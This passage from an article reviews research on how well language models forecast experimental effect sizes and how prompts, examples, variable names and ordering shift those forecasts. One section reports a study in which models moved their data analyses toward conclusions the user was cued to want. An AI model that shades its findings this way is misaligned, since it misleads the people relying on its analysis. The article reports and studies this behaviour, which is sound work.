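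The predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain it. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), a 2024 working paper on largely the same experiments, reports a correlation of 0.85. The Nature version adds 606 effects from 15 megastudies (experiments that compare many treatments at once), for which the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

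The predicted effects were about twice as large as the measured ones, as the economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the study. Imperfect forecasts can look too extreme or too moderate depending on whether predictions are regressed on outcomes or outcomes on predictions, but the gap here is larger than that artifact alone would produce. With a correlation of 0.85 and predictions twice the measured size, each additional point of predicted effect goes with about half a point of measured effect, or less.

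Tests that score only the direction of an effect miss this problem. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) gave a GPT model 1,261 conclusions from 276 economic field experiments. For each one, the model chose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement of no relationship, and it was right 78% of the time. Chen and colleagues had removed the numbers from 86 conclusions, so that "Job training increases income by 30%" became "Job training increases income". A model that predicted a gain of 3% or 300% would have scored just as well. Repeating the question didn't expose the errors either, because the model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%.

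Predicted effects can also be too small. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (2026) describes a test on a large archive of news headlines, in which GPT-4o-mini predicted the share of users who would click on each version. The predicted differences between versions were only 39% as large as the real ones. A prompt that shrinks predicted effects would make these forecasts worse, but might improve those of Ashokkumar and colleagues.

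In most of these studies, the model never states an effect. It gives separate answers with and without the treatment, and the researchers subtract one average from the other. Reasoning steps therefore act on the effect only indirectly. Suppose an instruction adds $a$ to every answer and a further $b$ to the answers of people who received the treatment. If the average answers were $m_1$ with the treatment and $m_0$ without it, the new predicted effect is

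$$(m_1 + a + b) - (m_0 + a) = (m_1 - m_0) + b$$

The shared part, $a$, cancels out. An instruction can therefore make every answer more realistic without changing the error in the predicted effect, or make the predicted effect more accurate while the answers get worse. Both outcomes occurred in two 2026 studies that took their reasoning steps from theories of human behavior.

### Asking about a speaker's knowledge and motives

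Mühlenbernd tested whether ideas from pragmatics, the study of how people interpret language in context, bring a model's social judgments closer to human ones. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 371 participants each read a short dialogue where someone gave a number exactly or approximately. In one scenario, Jamie says that a stolen bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500", speaking to an insurance agent, who needs an exact figure, or to a friend who is just curious. Participants then rated the speaker from 1 to 7 on six traits, such as competence and likeability.

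The experiment found ten significant effects. Five were main effects: people rated exact speakers as more competent, knowledgeable, well-prepared, helpful and pedantic. The other five were interactions, in which exactness improved a rating more when the situation called for it.

The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each rated every combination ten times. The control prompt repeated the instructions given to the human participants. One variant added reasoning steps about what the speaker might know and want. Another added a solved example about the alternatives a speaker could have chosen, and the last combined the two. The table shows the calibration deviation score, the average distance of the effect size ratios from 1, so lower is better:

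| Model | Control | Knowledge and motives | Alternatives example | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.393 | 0.402 | 0.348 | 0.304 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.538 | 0.310 | 0.720 | 0.312 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.480 | 0.848 | 2.094 | 1.338 |

All three models predicted the direction of all ten effects correctly with every prompt, so the prompts changed only the predicted sizes. The steps about knowledge and motives reduced the deviation by over 40% in Claude and Gemini but barely changed it in GPT-4o-mini. The alternatives example made Claude's and Gemini's predictions worse but slightly improved GPT-4o-mini's.

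The models' starting points may explain much of this difference. Claude and Gemini exaggerated the main effects, whereas GPT-4o-mini's were close to the human size or below it. If all of Claude's main effects were too large under each prompt, its average ratio is 1 plus the deviation score for main effects, or 1.85 with the control prompt, 1.45 with the steps and 2.24 with the alternatives example. Steps that make judgments more moderate help a model that exaggerates, but GPT-4o-mini had little exaggeration to correct, and its deviation on main effects rose slightly, from 0.325 to 0.360.

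Some differences in the table are too small to interpret. The 371 participants were spread over 24 combinations of scenario and condition, or about 15 people each. Judging by the published errors, individual ratings varied by about 1.3 points around their group averages, so the measured interactions are uncertain by about half a point in either direction. If the measured interaction is 1 point but the true one is 0.5, a model that predicts 1.5 has a ratio of 3 instead of 1.5. Gemini's large changes are probably real despite this uncertainty, but it makes little sense to rank prompts that differ by a few hundredths. Mühlenbernd notes that only the combined prompt improved every measure of size in every model, but for Claude's interactions the improvement was only from 0.231 to 0.228.

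### What the two prompts contained

The alternatives prompt combines reasoning with an example answer. In the example, a colleague named Sam says that a meeting starts "at around 9". The prompt gives a few sentences of reasoning about why an approximate answer can be appropriate and polite in this context, then rates Sam's politeness as 6. Any change in the model's ratings could come from the reasoning, the 6, or the example's format.

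Copying the 6 can't explain why Claude and Gemini exaggerated more, because if every rating moved a fifth of the way towards 6, all the differences between ratings would shrink by a fifth. The reasoning is a better explanation, but it accounts for only some of the results. A model that learned from Sam that approximate answers are fine in casual situations would rate approximate speakers higher there. This would make the interactions larger, as happened in Gemini, but it would make the main effects smaller, whereas they grew in both models. The prompt may have influenced the ratings in another way, for instance by making the contrast between exact and approximate wording more noticeable. Mühlenbernd similarly suggests that pointing out alternatives without mentioning uncertainty about the speaker amplifies contrasts.

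The four prompts cover every combination of steps and example, so the effect of the steps can be separated from that of the example. The steps reduced the deviation in Claude and Gemini with or without the example. The reduction for Claude was 0.23 without the example and 0.41 with it, and for Gemini it was 0.63 without and 0.76 with. Separating the effect of the example's reasoning from that of its number would require further prompts.

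The knowledge-and-motives prompt tells the model to list two or three plausible reasons for the speaker's wording and then rate the speaker, but it ends with "Give only the number, no other text." A model that follows the last line doesn't write the list, and GPT-4o-mini has no hidden reasoning in which to write it first. Claude Sonnet 4 reasons before answering only if the developer turns this on, and Mühlenbernd doesn't mention doing so. Claude's improvement therefore probably came from the instruction itself, without any written steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro always reasons before it answers and may well have worked through the list in its hidden reasoning, so its larger improvement could have come from either the instruction alone or those steps.

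The wording of the steps also weakens the link between the improvement and pragmatic theory. The second step calls for "a balanced social evaluation" in light of the uncertainty about the speaker. A model can comply by moving its ratings closer together, without considering anyone's motives. A control prompt that only requests a balanced rating would show how much of the improvement is due to the word "balanced".

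More realistic ratings didn't always bring more realistic effects. With the alternatives example, Claude's typical error on the ratings fell from 0.77 to 0.72 points, but its effects became more exaggerated. With the knowledge-and-motives steps, GPT-4o-mini's typical error fell from 0.81 to 0.60 points, but its effects hardly changed. In these cases the prompts mainly corrected errors that were common to the ratings of exact and approximate speakers.

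### Simulating a climate experiment in 62 countries

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, studied this mismatch on a much larger scale. They used an experiment in which 59,508 participants from 62 countries received one of 11 interventions about climate change or none. In one intervention, participants were told that 99% of climate scientists agree on global warming, and in another they wrote a letter from their future selves. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured as the number of trees (up to eight) planted in return for participants doing a tedious task. Li and Ji converted all three to a scale from 0 to 100.

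GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small models, simulated every participant one by one. The control prompt contained the person's profile, with details such as age, country, education and political views, and the text of the intervention if the person had received one. Two other prompts added material:

- The few-shot prompt added the real answers of six similar participants.
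- The framework prompt had the model first write a short analysis of the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation, and then answer with that analysis in view. It follows value-belief-norm theory, according to which values shape beliefs about the environment, beliefs create a sense of obligation, and that obligation leads to action.

Li and Ji tested five candidates on 5,093 people from the control group and chose these two by how closely the simulated answers matched individual people's answers. They couldn't use treatment effects to choose, because the sample had no treated participants. Anyone who uses a simulation before running the real experiment has the same problem.

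With the control prompt, the models missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points on average, and treatment effects by 8.7 to 9.4 points. The few-shot prompt gave the lowest individual errors in all three models, at 22.8 to 25.0 points, but it increased the error on treatment effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, that error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points in Gemini and from 8.4 to 44.2 in Claude. The value-belief-norm framework had mixed effects on individual errors, but it reduced the treatment-effect error in eight of the nine combinations and lowered the overall average to 5.4 to 5.8 points.

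The error in a predicted effect is the difference between the model's average errors for the treated and control groups, so accuracy on individuals can be a misleading guide to accuracy on effects. If a model rates everyone 10 points too high, the average individual error is 10 points, but the predicted effect is exactly right. If it is correct for the control group and 10 points too high for everyone in an equally large treated group, the average individual error is only 5 points, but the predicted effect is off by 10.

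### Where the examples came from

The six examples could have revealed part of the answer. Li and Ji drew them from people in the same country and experimental condition as the simulated person, and included their observed answers on the same outcome. The examples for treated and control participants therefore came from different groups, and the difference between the two sets of answers contained the true effect.

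This makes the result more surprising, because a simple program that predicts the average of the six examples for each person would come fairly close to the real group averages, as the errors of individual examples largely cancel out across many people. Its predicted effects would be roughly right too. Claude was off by 44 points on a 100-point scale, so it must have used the same material very differently. It may have counted the treatment twice, once from the intervention text and once from the examples, but this alone would hardly produce such a large error. The examples also show a few background features next to the answers on all items of an outcome, so the models may have relied too heavily on some of those features.

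The harm also didn't appear everywhere. Li and Ji repeated the comparison on two other climate experiments, one on resisting disinformation, with 5,948 participants in 12 countries, and one on communicating the scientific consensus, with 14,837 participants in 27 countries:

| Experiment | Prompt | Error on individual answers | Error on treatment effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Control | 28.1 | 26.5 |
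| Disinformation | Few-shot | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| Disinformation | Value-belief-norm | 29.7 | 4.3 |
| Consensus | Control | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Consensus | Few-shot | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Consensus | Value-belief-norm | 11.5 | 2.9 |

The examples improved both measures in the disinformation experiment and made no real difference in the consensus experiment. In both experiments, the framework had the lowest treatment-effect error and the worst individual fit. Its advantage on treatment-effect error is therefore more consistent than the harm from the examples, though that advantage is tiny in the consensus experiment.

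The few-shot prompt is still not a fair test of calibration examples, because it shows the model how particular people answered, whereas a calibration example shows how large an effect was. A user who has data from the same treatment condition also doesn't need a forecast, since they can calculate the effect by subtracting the averages.

### Why the framework may have reduced the error

The framework may have succeeded because it made the predicted effects smaller, whether or not value-belief-norm theory helped the models understand the interventions. The first-stage prompt mentions only the person's profile and the survey question, while the second-stage prompt also mentions survey materials. The analysis written in the first stage therefore seems to describe the person before the intervention. A model that bases its answer on this analysis gives the intervention text less weight, so its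 predictions for treated and untreated people are more similar. If the control prompt makes most predicted effects too large, shrinking them is enough to reduce the error.

A comparison with simple regressions supports this reading. Li and Ji also predicted the answers with two standard regression models, which missed the treatment effects by only 4.3 to 4.4 points. According to the notes on these figures, the regressions used background characteristics and pooled the participants from all conditions. Such a model has no information about who received which intervention, so it predicts effects near zero, apart from chance differences between the groups. If that is correct, the framework, which missed by 5.4 to 5.8 points, did somewhat worse than a forecast of no effect. However, the methods section describes separate regressions for each condition, which would have estimated the effects from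 the data. The two descriptions conflict, and the meaning of the comparison depends on which one is correct.

Random variation in the human data sets a lower limit on all these errors. Even a perfect forecast would miss the measured effect of an intervention on action in one country by about 5 points on average, because an average country has about 80 participants per condition and individual answers on action vary by at least 40 points. Against that limit, the regressions' error of about 7 points on action looks fairly good, and Claude's 8.4 with the control prompt looks not much worse.

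It is also unclear whether the theory mattered or only the written analysis. One of the five candidate prompts asked for general reasoning in the same two stages, but it had the worst individual fit, with an error of 24.9 points against 23.8 for the control prompt. Li and Ji therefore dropped it before they calculated any treatment effects. By their own findings, that was a poor reason to drop it, and a general analysis of the person might have reduced the treatment-effect error as much as the theory-based analysis did.

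### The theory's assumptions in the predictions

The framework made the average effect more accurate, but it also made the simulated answers follow the theory's view of human behavior. In the real data, people who believed more strongly in climate change planted hardly any more trees, and the correlation between belief and action was 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulation, it was 0.39 with the control prompt, 0.49 with the few-shot prompt and 0.75 with the framework. Squaring these correlations shows that belief accounts for about 1% of the variation in action among real people, 15% in the simulation with the control prompt and 56% with the framework.

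The treatment effects show the same pattern. Across countries, an intervention's effect on belief was almost uncorrelated with its effect on action in the human data (−0.03), but strongly correlated in the model's predictions with the framework (0.82). Li and Ji asked for the outcomes in separate runs, so the model wasn't keeping its answers consistent within one conversation. The written analysis is a more likely explanation, because it rates each person low, medium or high on the same three components before every answer.

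The framework may be an improvement for someone who only wants to know whether interventions of this kind have large effects, but it is a poor tool for choosing between an intervention that changes minds and one that changes behavior. The simulation barely distinguishes the two, although they differed in the experiment. The deviation scores and average errors above can't show this problem because each effect is scored separately.

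The effect of the interventions' content on the models' predictions also depended on the outcome. Li and Ji rewrote three intervention texts to argue the opposite. For the message about scientific consensus, this reduced GPT-4o-mini's overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.5 points and on policy support by 3.7. For action, however, removing the text's persuasive parts raised the error by 3.5 points, while reversing the argument lowered it by 1.3. The model's predictions for action thus seem to depend less on the intervention's content than on a general association between attitudes and behavior.

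These results come from small or older models, and such instructions may affect stronger models less. Vivalt's tests of newer models don't show whether this is true, because they didn't include a psychological theory of the outcome.

### Instructions that suggest the answer

A reasoning step can contain a hint about the expected result, and the hint may change the forecast rather than the reasoning. The request for a "balanced" evaluation is one example. In another, Li and Ji tried to weaken the link between attitudes and behavior by telling GPT-4o-mini that even when people's views on climate change shift, their everyday behavior often changes less or more slowly because of habits, costs and social context. This general statement is reasonable and contains no number.

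For the consensus message, the hint reduced the error on action by 2.1 points. For the message about changing social norms, it made almost no difference, and for the letter from one's future self, it increased the error by 8.1 points. The model had already underestimated the letter's effect, and the hint, which contained no information about whether the estimate was too high, lowered it further.

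A more neutral instruction did no better on action. When Li and Ji told the model that views and behavior are related but distinct, and that it should infer them separately, the error rose by 2.3 to 3.4 points for all three interventions. On belief and policy support, both instructions generally reduced the error, even though the hint about habits and costs concerns behavior. The models tended to overestimate effects on attitudes, so any sentence that makes their estimates more cautious could help.

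Hints about what the user wants can have a similar influence, even when the model is given the data. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, generated artificial data on the prices of medical procedures at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had gone through a merger. They built the merger's effect into the data, so they knew the correct answer. They had 14 models analyze the data, with and without cues about the result the user hoped for. The cues were irrelevant to the analysis but moved models away from the correct conclusion. The models most likely to be right with neutral wording were often among the most easily swayed.

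Allen and Peterson give two possible reasons. A more capable model knows a greater number of defensible ways to analyze the same data, so a cue can influence more of its choices. It may also be better at working out what the user wants to hear, and training on human ratings may have rewarded this. Greater capability often didn't protect the models in this test, although it could have done so by helping them recognize an irrelevant cue.

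The task was data analysis, so we can't infer from the result how many points a cue would add to a forecast. A forecast is probably at least as easy to shift, since the model has no measurements that would contradict a convenient number. Suppose the clinic from the earlier example says it hopes to justify paying for the reminder scheme, then asks the model to list ways a message could help. If the estimate is higher, the cause could be the stated hope, the one-sided list or both.

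## What a model learns from the values in few-shot examples

Solved examples can change a forecast in two ways. They can help the model draw on what it learned in training, such as how to recognize the kind of question and what a sensible answer looks like. They can also supply new data about how large outcomes are and how they depend on the inputs. The two trials in the clinic prompt, with effects of 2 and 4 percentage points, could do either. If the model uses them as data, unusual figures will make the forecast too large or too small, but it hardly matters whether the figures are typical if they only cue the model that such effects amount to a few points.

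### Random labels and random numbers

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that examples in classification prompts help mainly by showing which answers are possible, and much less by showing which answer belongs to which text. They tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. The prompt usually contained 16 solved examples, such as sentences labelled positive or negative. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Using random English words instead of the possible labels lowered it by a further 5 to 16 points when the model generated the label directly.

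There were exceptions to these averages. On a dataset of financial phrases, random labels lowered one model's performance by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also mention later work in which reversed rather than random labels lowered performance substantially. Min and colleagues did not test numerical predictions.

The values in the examples matter more when a model forecasts a number than when it chooses a label. In classification, even random labels show the model the full list of possible answers. A numerical forecast has no such list, and the outcomes in the examples show how large the answer should be, so changing them changes the scale of the forecast. Small disturbances also matter less in classification, because the answer stays the same as long as the correct label remains the most probable one, whereas any shift in a numerical forecast affects its score. Finally, a model knows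 from its training that "delightful" goes with "positive", but it is much less likely to know how much each additional mile lowers the price of a car.

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, ran a numerical version of the test with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. The models predicted American health insurance costs, the prices of used Toyotas and Maseratis, and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programs. Each case had up to three features, such as a person's age or a car's mileage. The study compared four prompts:

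- **Named features:** 10, 30 or 100 examples with the real feature names and outcomes.
- **Anonymised features:** the same numbers, with labels such as "Feature 1" and "Output" instead of the names.
- **Randomised outcomes:** the real names, but with random numbers in place of the outcomes. The numbers came from a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation of the dataset.
- **No examples:** the real names, plus the mean and standard deviation of the outcome.

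Randomised outcomes consistently gave the worst predictions, and the harm grew with more examples, especially at 100. A model that used the examples only as a reminder would have ignored the random outcomes and relied on the feature names. Predictions were better with named features than with anonymised ones, although the names hardly helped in the admissions data. Elsewhere, the gap was large with 10 examples and had nearly closed with 100, so knowledge about the features could replace some of the examples.

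The random numbers broke the link between features and outcomes, and they may also have done damage by putting impossible outcomes in the examples. Insurance costs had a mean of about $13,300 and a standard deviation of about $12,100, and a normal distribution with these values puts roughly one cost in seven below zero. For the car prices, it is about one in five. The examples would have included these negative values unless Nafar and colleagues removed them.

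They also had the models explain their reasoning before giving the estimate, and the predictions were comparable to those made without explanations. However, they tried this only with the no-example prompt, which states the mean and standard deviation. In one published answer, Llama 3 rates an applicant about one standard deviation above average and answers 0.88, the stated mean of 0.74 plus the stated standard deviation of 0.14. Because the prompt largely set the scale, the test doesn't show how an explanation affects a forecast when the model has to infer the scale.

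Models can also learn a relation from numbers alone. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models pairs of unnamed inputs and outputs generated from mathematical functions. In one test with 50 examples, only one of three inputs affected the output. Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14 and GPT-4 had 2.26, compared with 0.12 for linear regression, the ideal method for this task. In the linear tests, the language models did better than simple rules such as repeating the average of the examples, so they weren't just copying typical values. Nafar and colleagues object that some of the functions are close to simple formulas the models could have seen in training.

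### How knowledge and examples combine

In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) on many more datasets. The 20 datasets came from nine fields, with outcomes such as the strength of structural parts, the solubility of drugs and daily trips from bike-share stations. The prompts contained 0 to 100 examples with measured outcomes, and the models answered with a single number, without extended reasoning. The models did about as well as conventional methods, including on six datasets that became public only after the models' training data ended, so memorised data can't be the whole explanation.

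The main score is a version of $R^2$ that compares the squared errors with those of always predicting the average outcome $\bar{y}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is an actual outcome and $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average, and negative values are worse than that. Unlike the $R^2$ of a fitted line, this version penalises predictions on the wrong scale. The table shows medians across the models and datasets. The last column gives the sum of the absolute errors as a share of the sum of the actual values:

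| Examples | $R^2$ without names | $R^2$ with names | Error with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.4 | −0.335 | 66.0% |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.346 | 31.7% |
| 10 | 0.311 | 0.547 | 22.9% |
| 25 | 0.582 | 0.745 | 17.6% |
| 50 | 0.762 | 0.849 | 14.1% |
| 100 | 0.825 | 0.865 | 12.6% |

With names and five examples, the individual models' medians ranged from 0.177 for DeepSeek to 0.429 for GPT-5.2. Three strong conventional methods that learned from the same five examples scored between −0.066 and 0.015. Adding names helped roughly as much as doubling the number of examples. The models did about as well with names and 5 examples as without names and 10, and the same holds approximately further down the table.

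Five examples improved the models' estimate of the relation itself, in addition to any correction of the scale. Ma and colleagues calculated that the best possible linear rescaling of the forecasts made without examples would have raised their median $R^2$ only to 0.107. With five examples, the median was 0.346, and the best rescaling could not have lowered it. For tasks like these, linear rescaling can't replace the examples.

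Names helped only when they described the right numbers. With five examples, Ma and colleagues changed the match between names and values in several ways:

| Names in the prompt | Gain in median $R^2$ over no names |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.343 |
| Correct, but with rescaled values | 0.234 |
| Shuffled among the features | 0.046 |
| From an unrelated field | −0.063 |

The rescaling multiplied each column by its own undisclosed factor, either between 5 and about 32 or the reciprocal of such a number. This made the models' knowledge of typical sizes useless but left the direction of each relation intact, and about two thirds of the gain from the names remained. Most of that gain therefore came from knowing how the outcome depends on the features. With shuffled names, nearly all of the small remaining gain came from the name of the outcome, which was still correct.

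Telling the models to use this knowledge barely improved their accuracy. With five examples, an instruction to treat the feature names as meaningful raised the median $R^2$ by 0.014, and one that also told the models to consider causal relationships raised it by less than 0.001. With no examples, the median was slightly lower with either instruction. These figures measure accuracy, so individual predictions may have changed in ways that cancelled out, but they don't support the idea that a general instruction to think causally improves a numerical forecast.

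Written reasoning didn't help much. In a separate run with five examples, the models could generate up to about 2,000 tokens of reasoning before they answered. Their $R^2$ rose in 49 of 100 combinations of model and dataset when the prompt contained names, and in 46 when it didn't. With names, the predictions with and without reasoning had a median correlation of 0.93. Longer reasoning could have a different effect.

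### Examples that contradict what the model knows

In ordinary data, the names and the examples point to the same relation, so their influence is hard to separate. Ma and colleagues therefore built 25 tasks from textbook formulas, mostly from physics and engineering, in which two inputs play different roles. One concerns how far a beam bends under a load. The deflection $y$ depends on the width $x_1$ and the depth $x_2$ of the beam's cross-section:

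$$y = \frac{C}{x_1 x_2^3}$$

A beam's depth affects how far it bends much more than its width does. Width and depth were equal in all the examples, so a model couldn't tell from the numbers which was which. The test cases had unequal values. A beam 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep bends four times as far as one 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep, but someone who confuses the two inputs will expect the opposite.

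The relation score $T$ compares the two predictions for such a pair of inputs, $u$ and $v$, with the ratio that the formula $f$ implies:

$$T = \frac{\log \hat{y}(u,v) - \log \hat{y}(v,u)}{\log f(u,v) - \log f(v,u)}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions have the correct ratio, and −1 means they have width and depth swapped. A model that predicts the first beam will bend twice as far instead of four times as far scores 0.5. With the correct names, the median score was positive in all 25 tasks. Swapping the names made it negative in all of them, and with neutral names it was about 0.

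Next, in 12 of the tasks, Ma and colleagues replaced some of the five examples with ones that had unequal inputs and outcomes computed with the roles exchanged. These examples contradicted the names. Without names, the median score fell from 0 to −0.86 when all five examples were of this kind. With names, it started at 0.89 and fell only to −0.24. The prior weight expresses how much of the prediction still follows the model's earlier knowledge:

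$$\text{prior weight} = \frac{T_{\text{named}} - T_{\text{neutral}}}{1 - T_{\text{neutral}}}$$

It is 0 if the names make no difference and 1 if the model ignores the contradicting examples. The median scores give a prior weight of 0.89 with no contradicting examples, 0.56 with one and 0.33 with five. Averaged over one to five contradicting examples, it varied widely between models:

| Model | Average prior weight |
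|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 |

It also varied between formulas. For the shear strength of soil, the median prediction followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them, but for a bending-moment formula the average prior weight was only 0.17. A few calibration examples can therefore have a large effect on one question and none on another.

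This pattern resembles Bayesian updating. In the model that Ma and colleagues fitted to the predictions, Gemini 3 Flash typically starts with a 92% probability for the relation that the names imply, or odds of 11.5 to 1. Each contradicting example divides these odds by about 1.5. After five examples, the odds are about 1.4 to 1, which corresponds to a relation score of 0.17, close to the measured 0.13.

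In a further experiment with 20 examples per prompt, the prior weight fell towards 0 as the number of contradicting examples rose to 20. Ma and colleagues fitted their Bayesian model to the prompts with at most five contradicting examples and used it to predict the rest. The predicted and measured prior weights correlated at 0.87 or higher for every language model except DeepSeek. This is limited support for the Bayesian model, because each correlation rests on four points of a falling curve, and almost any declining curve would correlate well with those points. For single formulas, the predicted relation scores were typically off by 0.26 to 0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, the language models shift towards the examples about as fast as Bayesian updating implies, but they don't do so reliably on a given question.

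DeepSeek-V3.2 departs from the pattern because its predictions moved towards the contradicting examples faster with names than without them, which shouldn't happen if the names only supply prior knowledge. Despite its low prior weight, it also didn't learn readily from the examples. When four of five examples contradicted the names, it scored −0.10, almost the same as the −0.08 of GPT-5.2, which has a much higher prior weight. It didn't follow the names closely either, scoring only 0.20 when no examples contradicted them. Ma and colleagues suggest that models with a low prior weight may suit research in which new data depart from established knowledge, but a low weight can also result from a weak grasp of the names.

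### What unrepresentative examples do

A simple calculation shows how the same principle affects the size of a forecast. Suppose a model would predict an effect of 10 without examples, and the effects in the examples average 4. Suppose also that the model's own knowledge counts for as much as five examples. With $n$ examples, the prior weight $w$ and the prediction are then

$$w = \frac{5}{5+n}, \qquad \text{prediction} = 10w + 4(1-w)$$

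Whether the examples help depends on how large effects of this kind really are:

| Examples | Prior weight | Prediction | Error if the true effect is 4 | Error if the true effect is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

If the examples are representative and the true effect is 4, every additional example improves the forecast. If the true effect is 8 and the examples come from unusually weak treatments, the first few still help, because the model's forecast without examples was too high. The forecast passes the true value between the second and third example, and with more than ten examples it is worse than with none. Examples of unusually successful treatments raise the forecast instead. If they average 16, it rises to 13 with five examples and 14.8 with twenty. In each case the model updates correctly on the numbers it receives,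 and the error comes from how someone chose the examples.

More examples are therefore no protection against a biased selection. They make the forecast more stable, and repeated runs may agree closely on a wrong size. A user who wants to know how strongly a set of examples acts can estimate the prior weight by comparing the forecast with the control prompt:

$$w \approx \frac{\text{forecast with examples} - \text{example mean}}{\text{control forecast} - \text{example mean}}$$

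Forecasting close to the examples' average outcome works only if the new case resembles the examples. If it doesn't, a model that has learned how inputs relate to outcomes should move away from that average.

A skewed selection of examples can strongly shift a model's yes-or-no answers. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a language model judged whether answers were acceptable. With four randomly drawn sets of examples, it accepted between 54% and 58% of the answers on one benchmark. With a fifth set, which had a skewed mix of yes and no verdicts, it accepted 82%. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) found a similar sensitivity when models predicted which means of transport people had used, and recommends examples with a balanced mix of answers. For forecasts of magnitude, calibration examples should instead contain small, medium and large effects in the proportions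 in which they occur, which may mean including many effects close to zero.

### Number, order and range

How much additional examples help depends on the task. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples in classification, whereas Vacareanu and colleagues found that GPT-4's numerical predictions kept improving from 20 examples up to 500. A classifier can learn the possible answers from a few cases, but more data can keep improving estimates of the parameters in a numerical relation. Even so, the first few examples help most. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the first five examples halved the error, and it took roughly twenty more to nearly halve it again. In *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization* (2026), which concerns systems for numerical data, even one or two randomly chosen examples helped, provided that each input came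 with its own outcome.

A single example doesn't always help, however. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) varied the number, choice and order of examples together. They found that whether one example beat none depended heavily on which example it was, and that advice about the best number didn't always carry over to other sets and orders. They also tried to select examples that work well in any order, but these did worse than randomly chosen ones. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested small models on a classification task and found that the label of a single example affected the accuracy of most of them.

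The order of the examples can change the size of a forecast. When Nafar and colleagues sorted the examples without names from the smallest outcome to the largest, the average prediction rose, and when they reversed the order, it fell. Accuracy dropped in both cases, and dropped more with 100 examples than with 10. They suspect that the models continued the rising or falling series instead of using the features. Another possible explanation is that the models gave more weight to the examples closest to the question, which have the largest outcomes in an ascending list and the smallest in a descending one. Testing a list in mixed order that ends with a few large outcomes would separate the two explanations. A user who sorts calibration examples for readability may therefore shift the forecast without noticing.

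Newer models are also sensitive to the order of examples. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 and several open models, and found that performance varied about as much when the same examples were reordered as when entirely different sets were used. The tasks were classification and text generation, so the result doesn't show how much order changes a numerical answer. It does mean that researchers who compare two sets of examples, each in a single order, can easily mistake an effect of order for an effect of the values. Shuffling the examples for every request avoids this.

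There is less evidence on range. In the physics tasks, Ma and colleagues deliberately kept the range of the examples nearly constant, and in Schoenegger and colleagues' study the three example forecasts lay between 40% and 65% throughout. Bayesian reasoning suggests that range should matter even if the average stays the same. In the calculation above, the model's knowledge counts for as much as five examples if the variance of individual outcomes is five times the variance of the model's uncertainty about the average. If the outcomes are only half as spread out, their variance is a quarter as large, and the model's knowledge counts for just 1.25 examples. Five examples then lower the prediction to 5.2, as far as twenty did before. Leaving out extreme cases to make the examples tidier therefore makes them look like stronger evidence than they are.

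The clinic's figures would be an extreme case. The control forecast was 5, the two examples average 3, and the forecast with examples was 3, so the estimated prior weight is 0. If the model's own knowledge counted for five examples, it should have answered about 4.4. Two trials about unpaid fines and flu vaccination are weaker evidence about appointments than two trials of reminders would be. An answer of 3 could therefore mean that the model learned far too much from the examples, or that small numbers in the prompt pulled its estimate down regardless of what they described.

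## Anchoring on numbers that carry no information

The small numbers in the two trials may have pulled the clinic model's forecast down without the model learning anything from the trials. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. A user could test for it by replacing the trials with a sentence such as "The ticket machine in the waiting room shows number 3". The ticket number has nothing to do with reminders, so if the forecast follows it, the model is anchoring rather than learning.

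Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in people in 1974. Their participants saw a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one, according to Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*. The anchoring index expresses this difference as a share of the distance between the anchors:

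$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}} = \frac{45 - 25}{65 - 10} = 0.36$$

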